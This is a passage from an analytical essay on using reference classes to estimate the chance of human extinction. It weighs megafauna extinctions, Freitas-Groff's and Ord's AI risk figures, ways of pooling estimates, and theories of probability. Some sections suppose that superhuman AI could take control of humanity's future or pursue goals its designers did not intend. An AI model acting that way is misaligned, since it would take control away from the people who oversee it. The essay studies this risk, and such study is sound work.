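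He also counts only living apes, to avoid including species that didn't last long, but this may leave out other destructive newcomers. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) describes emerging evidence that earlier hominins helped to kill off giant tortoises and other large animals in Africa and Eurasia. Other researchers blame climate for many of those losses. If hominins did cause them, humans were not the only ape whose arrival led to extinctions, and dividing by eight makes the estimate too low.

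The extinction rate also depends on which victims are counted. Andermann and colleagues compared the number of mammal species alive 126,000 years ago with the number today. Elephants and their relatives fell from 17 species to 2, a loss of 88%. Primates fell from 430 to 407, a loss of 5%, and bats from 1,153 to 1,140, a loss of 1%. Humans are primates, and adults usually weigh more than 45 kilograms, so both the 50% for megafauna and the 5% for primates describe a class that includes humans. As in the example of John Smith, the consumptive Englishman, neither class contains the other.

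The 15.9% for all mammals is a projection from the conservation status of living species. Andermann and colleagues expect a smaller loss of 9.8%, from 5,714 species today to 5,156 in 2100, though they expect a loss of 17% for primates. They criticise some other projections for assuming that every threatened species will die out within a few decades.

### How much of the loss humans caused

The megafauna figures include every species that disappeared after humans arrived, whatever killed it. If a changing climate caused many of the extinctions, the figures overstate how many species a capable newcomer wipes out.

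Svenning and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found little support for climate as a major cause of the recent megafauna extinctions. Earlier ice ages were about as severe as the last one, but they didn't selectively eliminate large animals. The recent extinctions happened at different times in different places, generally around or after the arrival of humans. They were worst where no earlier hominin had lived. Australia lost almost all of its megafauna, while losses in Africa and southern Asia were moderate.

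Statistical models mostly support the view that humans caused the extinctions of mammal species. Andermann and colleagues found that human population size alone could reproduce the decline in mammal species with 96% accuracy. Global temperature reproduced it with 64% accuracy, hardly better than the 59% from a model with a constant extinction rate. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any quantity that grew rapidly towards the present would match an accelerating loss of species.

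*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the past population sizes of 139 surviving large species from their genomes. A model fitted to climate and population sizes between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago predicted later population sizes well at first, but it failed to predict the steep declines of the past 50,000 years. The paper's most accurate model used only the arrival of humans in each region.

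North America is the most disputed case. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) used radiocarbon dates to estimate human and large-animal populations there over time. It linked three cases of extinction to hunting and five to climate. *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) reanalysed the same dates with a method that allows for dating errors. It found no relationship between human and animal numbers, but animal populations fell when temperatures did. Critics objected that nobody has accurate population figures for the period, and Stewart's team defended the work in *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist* (2022).

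Archaeologists also disagree about what the first Americans ate. Fifteen well-documented sites contain the bones of mammoths or their relatives alongside stone points made by the Clovis people, early inhabitants of North America. Popular Archeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters* (2026) reports researchers' conclusion that nobody can tell from these sites whether the Clovis people killed or scavenged the animals. McMaster University's *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere, researchers find* reports that researchers who analyzed 50 sites from Alaska to South America concluded that the earliest inhabitants mainly hunted the largest animals available.

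The worldwide evidence favours humans as the main cause, though there is real doubt about North America. Climate and humans may also have acted together, but Cardini points out that humans could still have been decisive, because most of these animals had survived earlier swings in climate when humans were not present.

This dispute affects the estimate much less than the choice of newcomers does. If hunting explains only a third of the losses everywhere, roughly the share that Broughton and Weitzel found in North America, the 50% falls to 17% and the 6.25% to 2%. That changes the estimate by a factor of three, while choosing between humans and all primates changes it by a factor of 450.

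### Whether AI would behave like a new species

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI could well cause an existential catastrophe, but in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) he calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Greater intelligence is therefore not enough to gain control, which lowers the estimate. Freitas-Groff divides by the number of apes for a similar reason.

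One could reply that control depends on crossing a threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, perhaps the ability to use language and build on what earlier generations learned. An AI that matched people at nearly everything would also have crossed it, so there would be no reason to include gorillas when estimating the AI's effects.

Carlsmith also questions whether intelligence is the best explanation for human power. A single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People became powerful through groups, culture and technology, which again lowers the estimate for a machine that is merely clever. But Carlsmith notes that AI systems could form groups and invent technology too. This reply is convincing for AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, since that would include cooperating and inventing.

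Another difference, to which Carlsmith gives more weight, is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI. They can test a system before using it, or decide not to build it. This should lower the estimate, but how much depends on whether the control is good enough. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception, and training could similarly produce a machine with goals that its designers did not intend. We can't resolve this from the animal record, because none of the displaced species designed its replacement.

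Humans and the animals they brought with them wiped out other species by hunting them, spreading disease and taking their habitat. AI doesn't need people for food and can't catch their diseases, which suggests a lower estimate. Freitas-Groff replies that in all these cases the newcomer used its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that AI might do the same.

The reply works better for habitat loss than for hunting, and hunting seems to have caused most of the megafauna losses. Svenning and colleagues argue that altered habitats, dogs and disease can't explain why large animals suffered so much more than small ones. Habitat loss probably explains the more recent rise in extinctions among smaller mammals such as primates and rodents. Primates have lost only 5% of their species so far and rodents 3%, though the losses are still growing. If AI would mainly threaten people by taking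 land and resources, primates and rodents are a better guide than mammoths, and the undivided estimate drops by a factor of ten or more.

Experience with the newcomer may also matter. One explanation for Africa's light losses is that animals there adapted as hominins slowly became better hunters. Among mammals found only in Africa, 1.5% of species have disappeared in the past 126,000 years, against 12% in Australia, where humans arrived as skilled hunters. People who live with AI as it gradually improves may be more like the African animals, which would lower the estimate. If AI's abilities jumped suddenly, people would be more like the Australian animals.

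Some differences suggest more danger. Freitas-Groff has no strong view on whether the class gives figures that are too high or too low, but he leans towards too low. Superhuman AI would be more intelligent than both humans and its potential victims, and it might be able to improve itself, whereas humans took a very long time to reach their present abilities.

### How quickly the newcomer acts

Humans were also slow to cause extinctions. Freitas-Groff uses a 36,000-year period for the megafauna losses. If half of all species died out over that period at a constant risk, the risk was only 0.19% per century. This understates the risk in any one region, because humans reached different regions at different times. But Svenning and colleagues report that even within a region, losses often took thousands of years, and that people in South America killed megafauna for about 10,000 years. If half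 the species in a region died out over 5,000 years, the risk was 1.4% per century.

An AI that worked at the same pace would therefore pose a small risk in its first hundred years. On that assumption, Freitas-Groff puts the risk for the first ten years at about zero. Alternatively, he measures time by the amount of computation. He estimates a 24.7% chance that within ten years AI would have performed as many additional computations as all human brains had by the time of the megafauna extinctions. Multiplying the 67% for genera by 24.7% gives a ten-year risk of 16.5%. For the first fifty years, he applies the full 67%.

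Counting computations makes sense if thinking was what held humans back. But Svenning and colleagues say the decline was long because human populations and technology grew gradually. An AI could think very quickly and still have to wait for factories, or for people to do what it wanted. An AI's speed therefore raises the estimate above the per-century rates, but counting computations alone probably raises it too far.

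### Surviving without control

Gorillas are not extinct, but Bostrom's comparison is about who controls their future, which a count of extinctions doesn't measure. Such a count can also miss large declines among surviving species. Bergman and colleagues, who studied surviving large mammals, estimate that the total number of large wild animals has fallen by more than 90% over the past 50,000 years. Wild aurochs died out, but their domesticated descendants, cattle, survive in enormous numbers because people find them useful.

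A dominant species can also help weaker ones. Svenning and colleagues report that the number of European bison has risen more than 160-fold since the 1960s, as people in Europe have become more tolerant of large animals. The bison still depend on that tolerance.

To capture this kind of outcome, Freitas-Groff separately counted the resources that newcomers take, such as the land that humans now use, which is about half of the world's total. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of control, to fall between his extinction and resource figures. But the resource figures are a poor measure of the danger, because AI could manage half the economy on people's behalf without taking anything from them.

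Ord's 1 in 6 also includes catastrophes that leave survivors. At the undivided 50%, extinction by AI would account for the whole figure if there were a one in three chance that somebody builds such an AI within the century. At 6.25%, it would account for less than half even if somebody were certain to build one, and the rest would have to come from other hazards or from futures in which people survive as gorillas do.

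## How far the estimate moves when the class changes

The table below gives the chance that humans will go extinct within the next hundred years, as estimated from each of the six classes.

| Class | Trial | Outcome counted | Extra assumption needed | Result for a century | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species survival | a year, or a species-year | extinction | natural risk is no higher today than in the past | 0.0002% to 0.12% | directly, but for natural hazards only |
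| Mass-death events | a year | death of a large share of humanity | one in ten events that kill five billion people ends in extinction | 0.3% | only with a further step, from deaths to extinction |
| Nuclear near misses | an incident | nuclear war | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 35 nuclear wars ends in extinction | 0.003% to 2.3% | only with a further step, and for one hazard |
| Feared technologies | an invention, or a category of them | extinction | one to five new categories appear | 4.5% to 18% | directly, but for new technologies only |
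| Failed predictions | a prediction | whether it came true | a prior from somewhere else | no rate, only a weight for warnings | no |
| Displaced species | a species that met a newcomer | extinction | somebody builds superhuman AI, which has its full effect within the century | 0.11% to 50% | only with a further step, and for one hazard |

The 0.3% estimate for mass-death events comes from extending the curve in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* much further than Steinhardt did. On the extended curve, an event that kills five of the world's eight billion people has about a 3% chance of happening in a century. No event on record came close to that size. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in ten such events would lead to extinction, which reduces the 3% to 0.3%.

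The near-miss row deserves even less trust, because Baum and colleagues declined to draw a probability from their list and the ratios in *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* come from industrial accidents. Rethink Priorities' estimate of a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war provides a partial check. Under the same two assumptions about what follows a war, it gives 0.07% to 1.9% per century, which is within the row's range.

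The highest result in the table is more than 200,000 times the lowest, but much of that gap comes from the rows covering different hazards rather than from disagreement. A person could consistently believe in a 0.1% chance of extinction from natural causes, 1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI. If the three risks are independent, the combined risk is about 11%. Averaging them would give 3.7%, which is too low because the combined risk can't be lower than the risk from AI alone.

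Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 falls inside only two of the ranges, those for feared technologies and displaced species. For feared technologies, a result that high comes mostly from the Jeffreys prior. For displaced species, it requires superhuman AI to be more than twice as dangerous as the average great ape in that class, even if somebody is certain to build it. Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that leave survivors, so a lower estimate for extinction alone wouldn't contradict it.

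### Several classes for one hazard

Measuring how much the choice of class matters requires keeping the hazard the same. Freitas-Groff did this in 2023 for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. He used displaced species, threatening inventions, known extinction threats, product defects and the harm that AI systems had done so far as reference classes.

In the class of known extinction threats, AI is one more thing that people argue could kill everyone. The class contains 16 yearly estimates for such threats, including asteroids, exploding stars, bioterrorism, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Freitas-Groff admitted only estimates with some empirical basis, which excluded Ord's judgements about human-made risks. That rule favours low figures, because the hazards that scientists can calculate are mostly natural and rare. He expects the class to give too low a figure for AI, since something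 that pursues a goal could kill every last person more easily than an accident could. He still sees a reason to keep the class, because extinction from any cause requires nearly everyone to die at around the same time, and the rarity of that outcome should inform any estimate.

He collected American figures on product defects in cars, drugs and meat. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, and 8.2% for a fault that could kill. Drug companies withdraw about 1.4% of new drugs for safety reasons. He puts the chance that a piece of meat kills someone through a defect at about 2 in 10 billion. The highest figure is nearly three billion times the lowest, and nothing about AI determines whether the right comparison is a car recall or a death from meat. Recall rates also depend on how strict a society is, so they can rise as products become safer. He considers product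 defects one of the least informative classes.

He trusts the record of AI incidents least. It contained at most a few dozen cases in which an AI system had killed people, and none of the curves he fitted to the death tolls passed a test of fit.

These are his results for the first fifty years of superhuman AI:

| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
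| Threatening inventions (Jeffreys prior) | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI incidents to date | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| All classes pooled | 3.75% | 0.032% |

(A geometric mean of small chances can't exceed their arithmetic mean. It does so for AI incidents because Freitas-Groff replaced the zeros with the smallest non-zero estimate before taking the geometric mean, but apparently not before taking the arithmetic one.)

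For the pooled figures, he gave the most weight to displaced species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. The two results use the same inputs and weights, but one is 116 times the other.

### Why the two means differ

An arithmetic mean adds the estimates, while a geometric mean multiplies them. For two estimates *p* and *q* with equal weight, the formulas are

arithmetic mean = (p + q)/2

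geometric mean = √(p × q)

Freitas-Groff took the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities, but for small chances the two are almost the same. With equal weight on only his two most heavily weighted classes, displaced species and known extinction threats, the arithmetic mean is 3.3% and the geometric mean is 0.014%. If every figure for known extinction threats were a hundred times too high, correcting them would leave the arithmetic mean at 3.3%, because that class adds almost nothing to the sum, but would cut the geometric mean to a tenth of its value. The arithmetic mean therefore depends almost entirely on the highest estimates, while the geometric mean depends as much on the low estimates as on the high ones.

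One entry in his list is a published upper bound of 10^−660 a year on the chance that empty space collapses. With equal weights, that entry alone would have lowered the geometric mean of the 16 threats by about 40 orders of magnitude. It didn't, apparently because the spreadsheet rounded the number to zero and his rule for zeros then replaced it with a larger one.

The appropriate mean depends on what the weights stand for. If a weight is the credence that a class gives the true risk, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a risk of 6.7% can't have an overall estimate below 3.3%, however small the alternative is. Freitas-Groff took the geometric mean from an argument about pooling forecasts, in which several people estimate the same quantity, each with some error. Reference classes are more like rival hypotheses about which part of the past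 AI resembles, so the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. But the answer then depends heavily on the weight for a single class, and Freitas-Groff set the weights by intuition.

The same dispute arose over war. Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction* fitted 111 types of curve to yearly war deaths as a share of the world's population. A power law gave a 0.012% chance of extinction a year. A generalised Pareto curve, the type recommended for such data in the statistical theory of extreme events, gave exactly zero. Grilo took the median of all 111 curves, about 6 in 100 trillion a year. Stephen Clare, who had earlier used a power law, replied that his own estimate had been too high but that Grilo's was far too low. He argued that it implied one extinction-causing war every 15 trillion years, in a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads, and that almost no evidence could raise so small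 a number to a plausible level.

Clare preferred some kind of mean. Grilo objected that the mean of the top 33 curves was about 1 in 10 trillion, and that adding a 34th raised it more than 50 million times, to 6 in a million. He thought a single outlier should not have that much influence, and he is right that weighting all the curves equally is hard to defend. But the median errs in the other direction by ignoring how high the outlier is, as though the power law had no chance of being correct. Grilo did describe his figure as a starting point based on past wars, not his own best guess.

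Freitas-Groff's probability of extinction caused by AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets his classes. That range is narrower than the range of individual estimates, which run from zero to 67%. The upper end equals Ord's headline figure but covers a single hazard, a narrower outcome and a shorter period. He calls the work rough and non-academic, says he sometimes played "a bit fast and loose" with the model, and encourages readers to adjust the results.

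### Five choices that move the result

Five separate choices account for the differences between estimates. The table gives an example of each from the cases so far.

| Choice | Example | Lower result | Higher result | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to the class | AI as an average primate, or as a human | 0.11% | 50% | 450 |
| Which outcome counts | a pandemic that ends in permanent collapse or extinction, or one that could start a collapse | 0.0001% | 5% | 50,000 |
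| What a trial is | every threatening invention, or a number inferred from today's technologies | 0.5% | 5.9% | 11 |
| Which prior applies | even odds that invention holds no fatal danger, or Laplace's prior | 0.11% | 28% | 250 |
| How to pool | geometric or arithmetic mean of the AI estimates | 0.032% | 3.75% | 116 |

The factors can't be ranked as they stand, because some are much easier to remove than others. The largest disappears once both sides specify the outcome they mean. Freitas-Groff's drug figures show an even larger gap for the same reason. Regulators or companies report a safety problem with 32% of new drugs after approval, but he puts the chance of dying from a drug that its maker withdraws for safety reasons at about 1 in 70 million.

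The choice of trial matters mainly when the question is about a single invention, as it is for AI. In an estimate for a whole century, the number of future inventions nearly cancels the effect of that choice.

Switching between Laplace's prior and Jeffreys' changes the estimate of a small risk by only a factor of two. The factor of 250 in the table comes from one of its two priors allowing that the catastrophe may be impossible. We can't determine from a record without catastrophes how much credence that possibility deserved at the outset.

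The hardest choice to settle is which class an unprecedented catastrophe belongs to, because more data on past cases wouldn't help. This choice also affects pooling, since two similar classes would have similar means.

### The evidence for starting from base rates

Psychologists have good evidence that people pay too little attention to base rates. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. These decision makers take what the paper calls the inside view, which means they forecast from the plans and details of the case at hand. Kahneman and Lovallo expect forecasts based on how similar cases turned out, which they call the outside view, to be more realistic when people apply both with equal skill.

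Kahneman's favourite example is a team he worked with that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in about two years. A colleague, Seymour Fox, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight. In McKinsey Quarterly, he calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke that proves nothing. His general claim is only that the outside view shows roughly how large the answer should be "if the reference class is properly chosen".

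Experiments support this. In one, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished it one day early, as they said they usually did. *The outside view* reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and that they have used a database of major projects built by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg to adjust cost estimates for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram.

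Evidence from forecasting tournaments supports a similar habit. Freitas-Groff cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, which reports that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. He argues that the best method for problems where results can't be checked is one that has already worked on problems with checkable results.

That is a reasonable argument for looking at base rates first, but it gives much less support to any particular base rate for extinction. Rail planners have a long list of finished railways, and nobody seriously disputes that the next railway belongs on it. The experiments compare people who used an obvious class with people who ignored it. They don't test what happens when the available classes give base rates that differ by a factor of a thousand, and they can't show how well anyone chooses among classes that contain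 no case of the event.

Steinhardt warns that stories about a catastrophe are usually too specific to be probable and replace many interacting causes with a short chain. A detailed story can make extinction seem too likely, just as a detailed plan makes an early finish seem too likely. Base rates are a useful check on both, even when they are imprecise.

### Reference class tennis

Critics compare Yudkowsky's warnings about AI to Ehrlich's. He is also the best-known critic of this use of the outside view. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he accepts the result about student essays. He compares a student's next essay to another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls, because the past essays resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same forces are at work each time. He thinks the experiments justify relying on the class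 and ignoring further argument only under those conditions.

Yudkowsky complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side argues from a different class. A contributor to LessWrong had dismissed the idea that AI would rapidly transform the world by classing it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. The economist Robin Hanson instead classed it with the few occasions when growth suddenly sped up, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. From the growth rates before and after each of them, he projected that the next would have the economy doubling every one to two weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. Nobody could show beforehand which class was correct, although whoever turned out to be right could claim afterwards that it had been his.

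Yudkowsky objected even more to the claim that the argument should then stop. Hanson had written that people who reject the outside view usually do so to show off inside knowledge, which makes any reply look like vanity. In the comments, Hanson denied trying to end the discussion and pointed out that he had spent a lot of time on the details of Yudkowsky's case. He saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and suggested that each side compare how well its preferred concepts had worked in the past. That is a fair answer to the charge of ending the conversation, but it doesn't solve the problem of reference class tennis, because the two sides would still have to agree on which past uses of a concept to count.

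Freitas-Groff replies to both complaints. He says a base rate should begin a discussion, and people should then adjust it in light of other arguments. On tennis, he replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results still shows what range is reasonable. Readers can also see which class someone has to rely on to reach a very high or low number.

The last of these points is the strongest. In Freitas-Groff's exercise, only the undivided figures for large animals put the chance of extinction well into double digits. Anyone who thinks that AI will more likely than not cause human extinction therefore needs either that comparison or an argument that doesn't come from a reference class. The dispute is then about whether AI resembles the first humans to reach Australia, rather than about a number, and people can at least discuss that with evidence. The point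 about the spread is weaker, because the spread depends on which classes somebody thought to include, and Freitas-Groff himself concludes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". Adding ten more natural hazards to the list, for example, would make low estimates look more typical without adding any information about AI.

### Rules for choosing a class

Similarity of cause is the most promising rule. Steinhardt looked for properties that his historical catastrophes shared, then asked which new technologies have them. He argues that novelty alone can't justify an estimate far above the base rate, because none of the many new technologies in history had caused a catastrophe by his definition. A technology warrants a higher estimate if it can copy itself, like a plague, or coordinate, like an army.

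This rule excludes some bad comparisons, such as using 200,000 years of human survival to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, or the harmless arrival of a new species of lemur to estimate the risk from AI. But large catastrophes rarely have one cause. According to the leading account of the Black Death, a changing climate in Asia drove rodents towards populated areas, and famine had already weakened people in Europe. The Black Death could therefore be classed as an epidemic, a famine or a climate disaster. Judging whether a new hazard shares the causes of an old one also requires a theory of how the new hazard works, which is part of the inside view that the reference class was supposed to replace. Even after analysing causes, Steinhardt had to rely on his own judgement to estimate how much AI adds to the risk.

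Using more than one class is a good way to test whether a result depends on the choice of class. The estimate for natural extinction mostly doesn't. Nearly all the records that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared imply a risk well below 1% a century, and their agreement is meaningful because the evidence comes from largely separate sources. The agreement among estimates of nuclear war is weaker evidence, since most of them draw on the Cuban missile crisis. For AI, the classes disagree, and adding another would not change that. Freitas-Groff gives less weight to classes that largely repeat each other, which helps with double counting but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

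A third rule is to fix the class before seeing the result. Yudkowsky suspects that people often decide on a conclusion first and then search for a class that supports it. Medical researchers guard against a similar temptation by registering what they will measure before a trial begins. It is too late to do this with existing extinction records, because anyone choosing a class already knows that it contains no human extinctions and can roughly guess the resulting estimate. With new data, an analyst could publish a definition of a nuclear near miss now and apply it only to later incidents, though secrecy might delay the count by decades.

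For the old records, the closest substitute is to publish every choice in a form that others can change. Steinhardt shared the program that compiled his list of catastrophes, and Freitas-Groff invites readers to copy his spreadsheet and try their own weights.

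## Whether a probability that depends on the class means anything

If nobody can show which reference class is right for an unprecedented catastrophe, it is unclear what a headline figure such as Ord's 1 in 6 means. Its meaning depends partly on how Ord reached the figure, because only some of his estimates come from a record of past events.

### How Ord reached 1 in 6

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years separately for each hazard:

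| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, eruptions and other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 |

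Toby Ord explained some of his reasoning to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He based his estimates for natural hazards on humanity's survival record, as in his paper with Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall.

He had a reason to give engineered pandemics a higher probability, but no count to base the number on. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and they kill their hosts only when that helps them spread, whereas a weapons programme or a cult could try to design a disease that kills everyone. This is a good reason to think engineered diseases are more dangerous, but it doesn't show that they are 330 times as dangerous, as his numbers imply, rather than 30 or 3,000 times.

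Ord's 10% for AI is the product of two guesses. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, roughly in line with expert opinion at the time, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He supported the 20% with a version of Bostrom's gorilla argument, comparing people with orangutans and blackbirds. If he had instead used Freitas-Groff's figures for megafauna species, 50% or 6.25%, the product would have been 25% or about 3%.

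The 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks is the strangest entry, because nobody can choose a reference class for a hazard nobody has thought of. In the interview, Ord suggested plotting when people discovered each known hazard to see whether the discoveries were running out. He saw no particular sign that they were, but he had not made the plot.

The nine estimates combine to 17.8% if the risks are treated as independent, and rounding can explain the difference from 1 in 6. The four largest make up 98% of the sum, and all four are mostly judgement. Only the last row comes straight from a long record, and deleting it would lower the total by about 0.01 percentage points.

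### How precise the numbers are

Ord warns readers not to treat the estimates as precise or completely objective. He says they should show the right order of magnitude, but that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The total would be 6% if all nine were three times too high, and 47% if they were all three times too low.

Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, suspected that even this was too strong a claim. He tentatively thought that some uncertainty about the order of magnitude may still be appropriate after a decade of work, though he expected this to vary by hazard. The possible error is also lopsided, because the true risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than 1 in 10 but not a hundred times higher.

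Aird was also unsure what the AI estimate covers. It clearly includes a system that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, but it may not include one that faithfully serves a malicious owner or one that makes nuclear war more likely as a side effect. He suspected that 1 in 1,000 was too high for other environmental damage, a category that includes overpopulation and the loss of species, but admitted he had no real argument for a lower number.

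A reader objected that the estimates can't be accurate or inaccurate because they are Ord's beliefs, so "a factor of 3" can only describe how far new information might change them. That seems too hasty, because Aird and Ord were plainly disagreeing about something other than Ord's state of mind. But it is hard to say what, because nobody can check the figure against a record of outcomes, as they could a weather forecast. Humanity will either suffer an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years or not, and either outcome is compatible with a probability of one in six.

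### Von Mises and the single case

The mathematician Richard von Mises held that such numbers are not probabilities. He defined a probability as the frequency that an outcome settles towards in a long series of repeatable trials, which he called a collective. A battle belongs to no collective, so the probability of winning it, he wrote, "has no place in our theory of probability". He compared the mistake to using the physicist's definition of work to calculate the "work" an actor does in reciting a part.

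Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, quotes this passage and defends it. He argues that scientific concepts become precise by covering less than the everyday words do, and that the same is true of probability. He imagines tossing two coins once each and then destroying them. A theory gives the first a 0.4 chance of heads and the second 0.6. A gambler who believed the theory would bet differently on the two coins, but Hubert can't see what physical difference the numbers describe.

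Some philosophers have looked to physics for single events that have probabilities. Karl Popper gave up the frequency theory partly because of cases such as the decay of one particular atom. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) replies that physicists can assign a probability to a single atom's decay only because they can measure many atoms like it. This method isn't available for human civilisation, because nobody can measure many civilisations.

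On this view Ord's 1 in 6 isn't a probability, so it can't be too high or too low. The view is consistent, but it rules out much more than Ord's estimate. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid whose path may cross the Earth's next year. That asteroid can hit or miss only once, yet most people would think it had a probability of hitting. A frequentist could reply by looking at how often earlier orbit predictions with the same margin of error turned out to be wrong. This works well, but it puts the asteroid in a reference class, so the frequentist again faces the problem that von Mises avoided.

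### Hájek's argument that everyone has the problem

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the reference class problem affects the rivals of the frequency theory as well. Critics often treat it as a fatal flaw in the frequency theory alone.

The classical theory defines probability by counting equally possible cases, so someone has to decide what the cases are. Harling faced this choice with Bostrom's urn, where counting years gave a 28% chance of disaster and counting dollars of output gave 90%. Propensity theories, such as Popper's, define probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so the probability depends on which facts belong to the set-up. Logical theories define it as how strongly evidence supports a claim, so it varies with the evidence and with the language used to state that evidence.

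Some versions of these theories avoid the reference class problem. The most permissive subjectivism, for instance, allows any set of opinions that obeys the rules of probability, so it needs no reference class. Hájek calls such versions "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why a probability should guide anyone's reasoning or actions.

His own proposal splits the problem in two. The metaphysical half asks what *the* probability of an event is. Hájek thinks this question has a false premise, because every probability is conditional on something. A train has one speed relative to the ground and another relative to a train on the next track, and nobody asks which is its real speed. In the same way, using the extinction rates from the fossil and molecular records:

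P(dies out within a century | a primate species) ≈ 0.0012%

P(dies out within a century | a hominin species) ≈ 0.011%

A probability conditional on being a primate can differ from one conditional on being a hominin without contradicting it, even though humans are both. The two would contradict each other only if each were given as the unconditional probability for humans. Many of the conflicts between reference classes disappear once each probability is stated with its condition.

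The other half of the problem is epistemological. A person who has to act needs to know which of these probabilities to act on, and Hájek concedes that his proposal doesn't answer that question. This is the half that matters for estimates of extinction. His proposal does clarify what is odd about a headline figure like Ord's 1 in 6. That figure is also conditional, but on everything Ord knew and believed in 2020, which no reader can inspect.

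### What constrains a credence

Most people who publish such figures would accept that they are credences, which gives the figures a clear meaning. Someone with a credence of 1 in 6 is as confident of an existential catastrophe as they are that a fair die will land on six. Interpreting the figures this way also avoids Hubert's objection about the two coins, as he acknowledges, because a credence describes a person's confidence, not a physical process.

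If Ord's figure is a credence, it tells us only what Ord believes unless some standard makes one credence better than another. The rules of probability provide a weak standard. They rule out putting the risk from AI at 1 in 5 and the total risk, which includes it, at 1 in 6, but they allow a total of 1 in 6 million.

Risk analysts have proposed a much stronger constraint on credences. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), which follows a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, accepts that probabilities apply to unique events and reflect information, not the physical world. It adds that "given the same background knowledge, rational agents must assign the same probabilities". If so, a credence about an event that never repeats can still be wrong, because it can differ from what the shared information supports.

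The requirement that people with the same information hold the same credence is easy to apply to a die, since its symmetry leads everyone to the same answer, and to car insurance, where there are millions of crashes to count. It is much harder to apply to the Cuban missile crisis, where Kennedy and Bundy attended the same meetings and gave odds that differed by a factor of at least 33. A defender could say that their background knowledge differed in other ways, or that one of them was irrational. Either could be true, but if nobody can ever tell whether two people have broken the requirement, it doesn't help us choose between their numbers. To get from shared information to a single credence, people also need a rule for deciding which past cases count and how much, so the reference class problem returns, as Hájek said it would.

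### The argument that the evidence can't settle it

Subjectivists usually reply that starting opinions don't matter for long, because two people who keep applying Bayes' rule to the same evidence should end up close together. The February 2026 LessWrong essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this fails for catastrophes such as human extinction by AI.

The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at about the same value from the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid impact qualifies, although no human has seen one, because each new observation of an orbit bears directly on it. The essay's claim is that nothing comparable exists for AI. Bayes' rule, in the form that compares two models, is

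new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one model divided by its probability under the other. If both models predict the same uneventful history, the ratio is near 1 and the odds of one model over the other barely change.

Suppose one model gives a 20% chance that superhuman AI causes extinction within a century of its arrival, and the other gives 0.1%. Both say that nothing of the kind happens before it arrives. This is what three people would estimate for that century:

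| Starting credence in the 20% model | Estimate at the start | Estimate after any number of quiet years before superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

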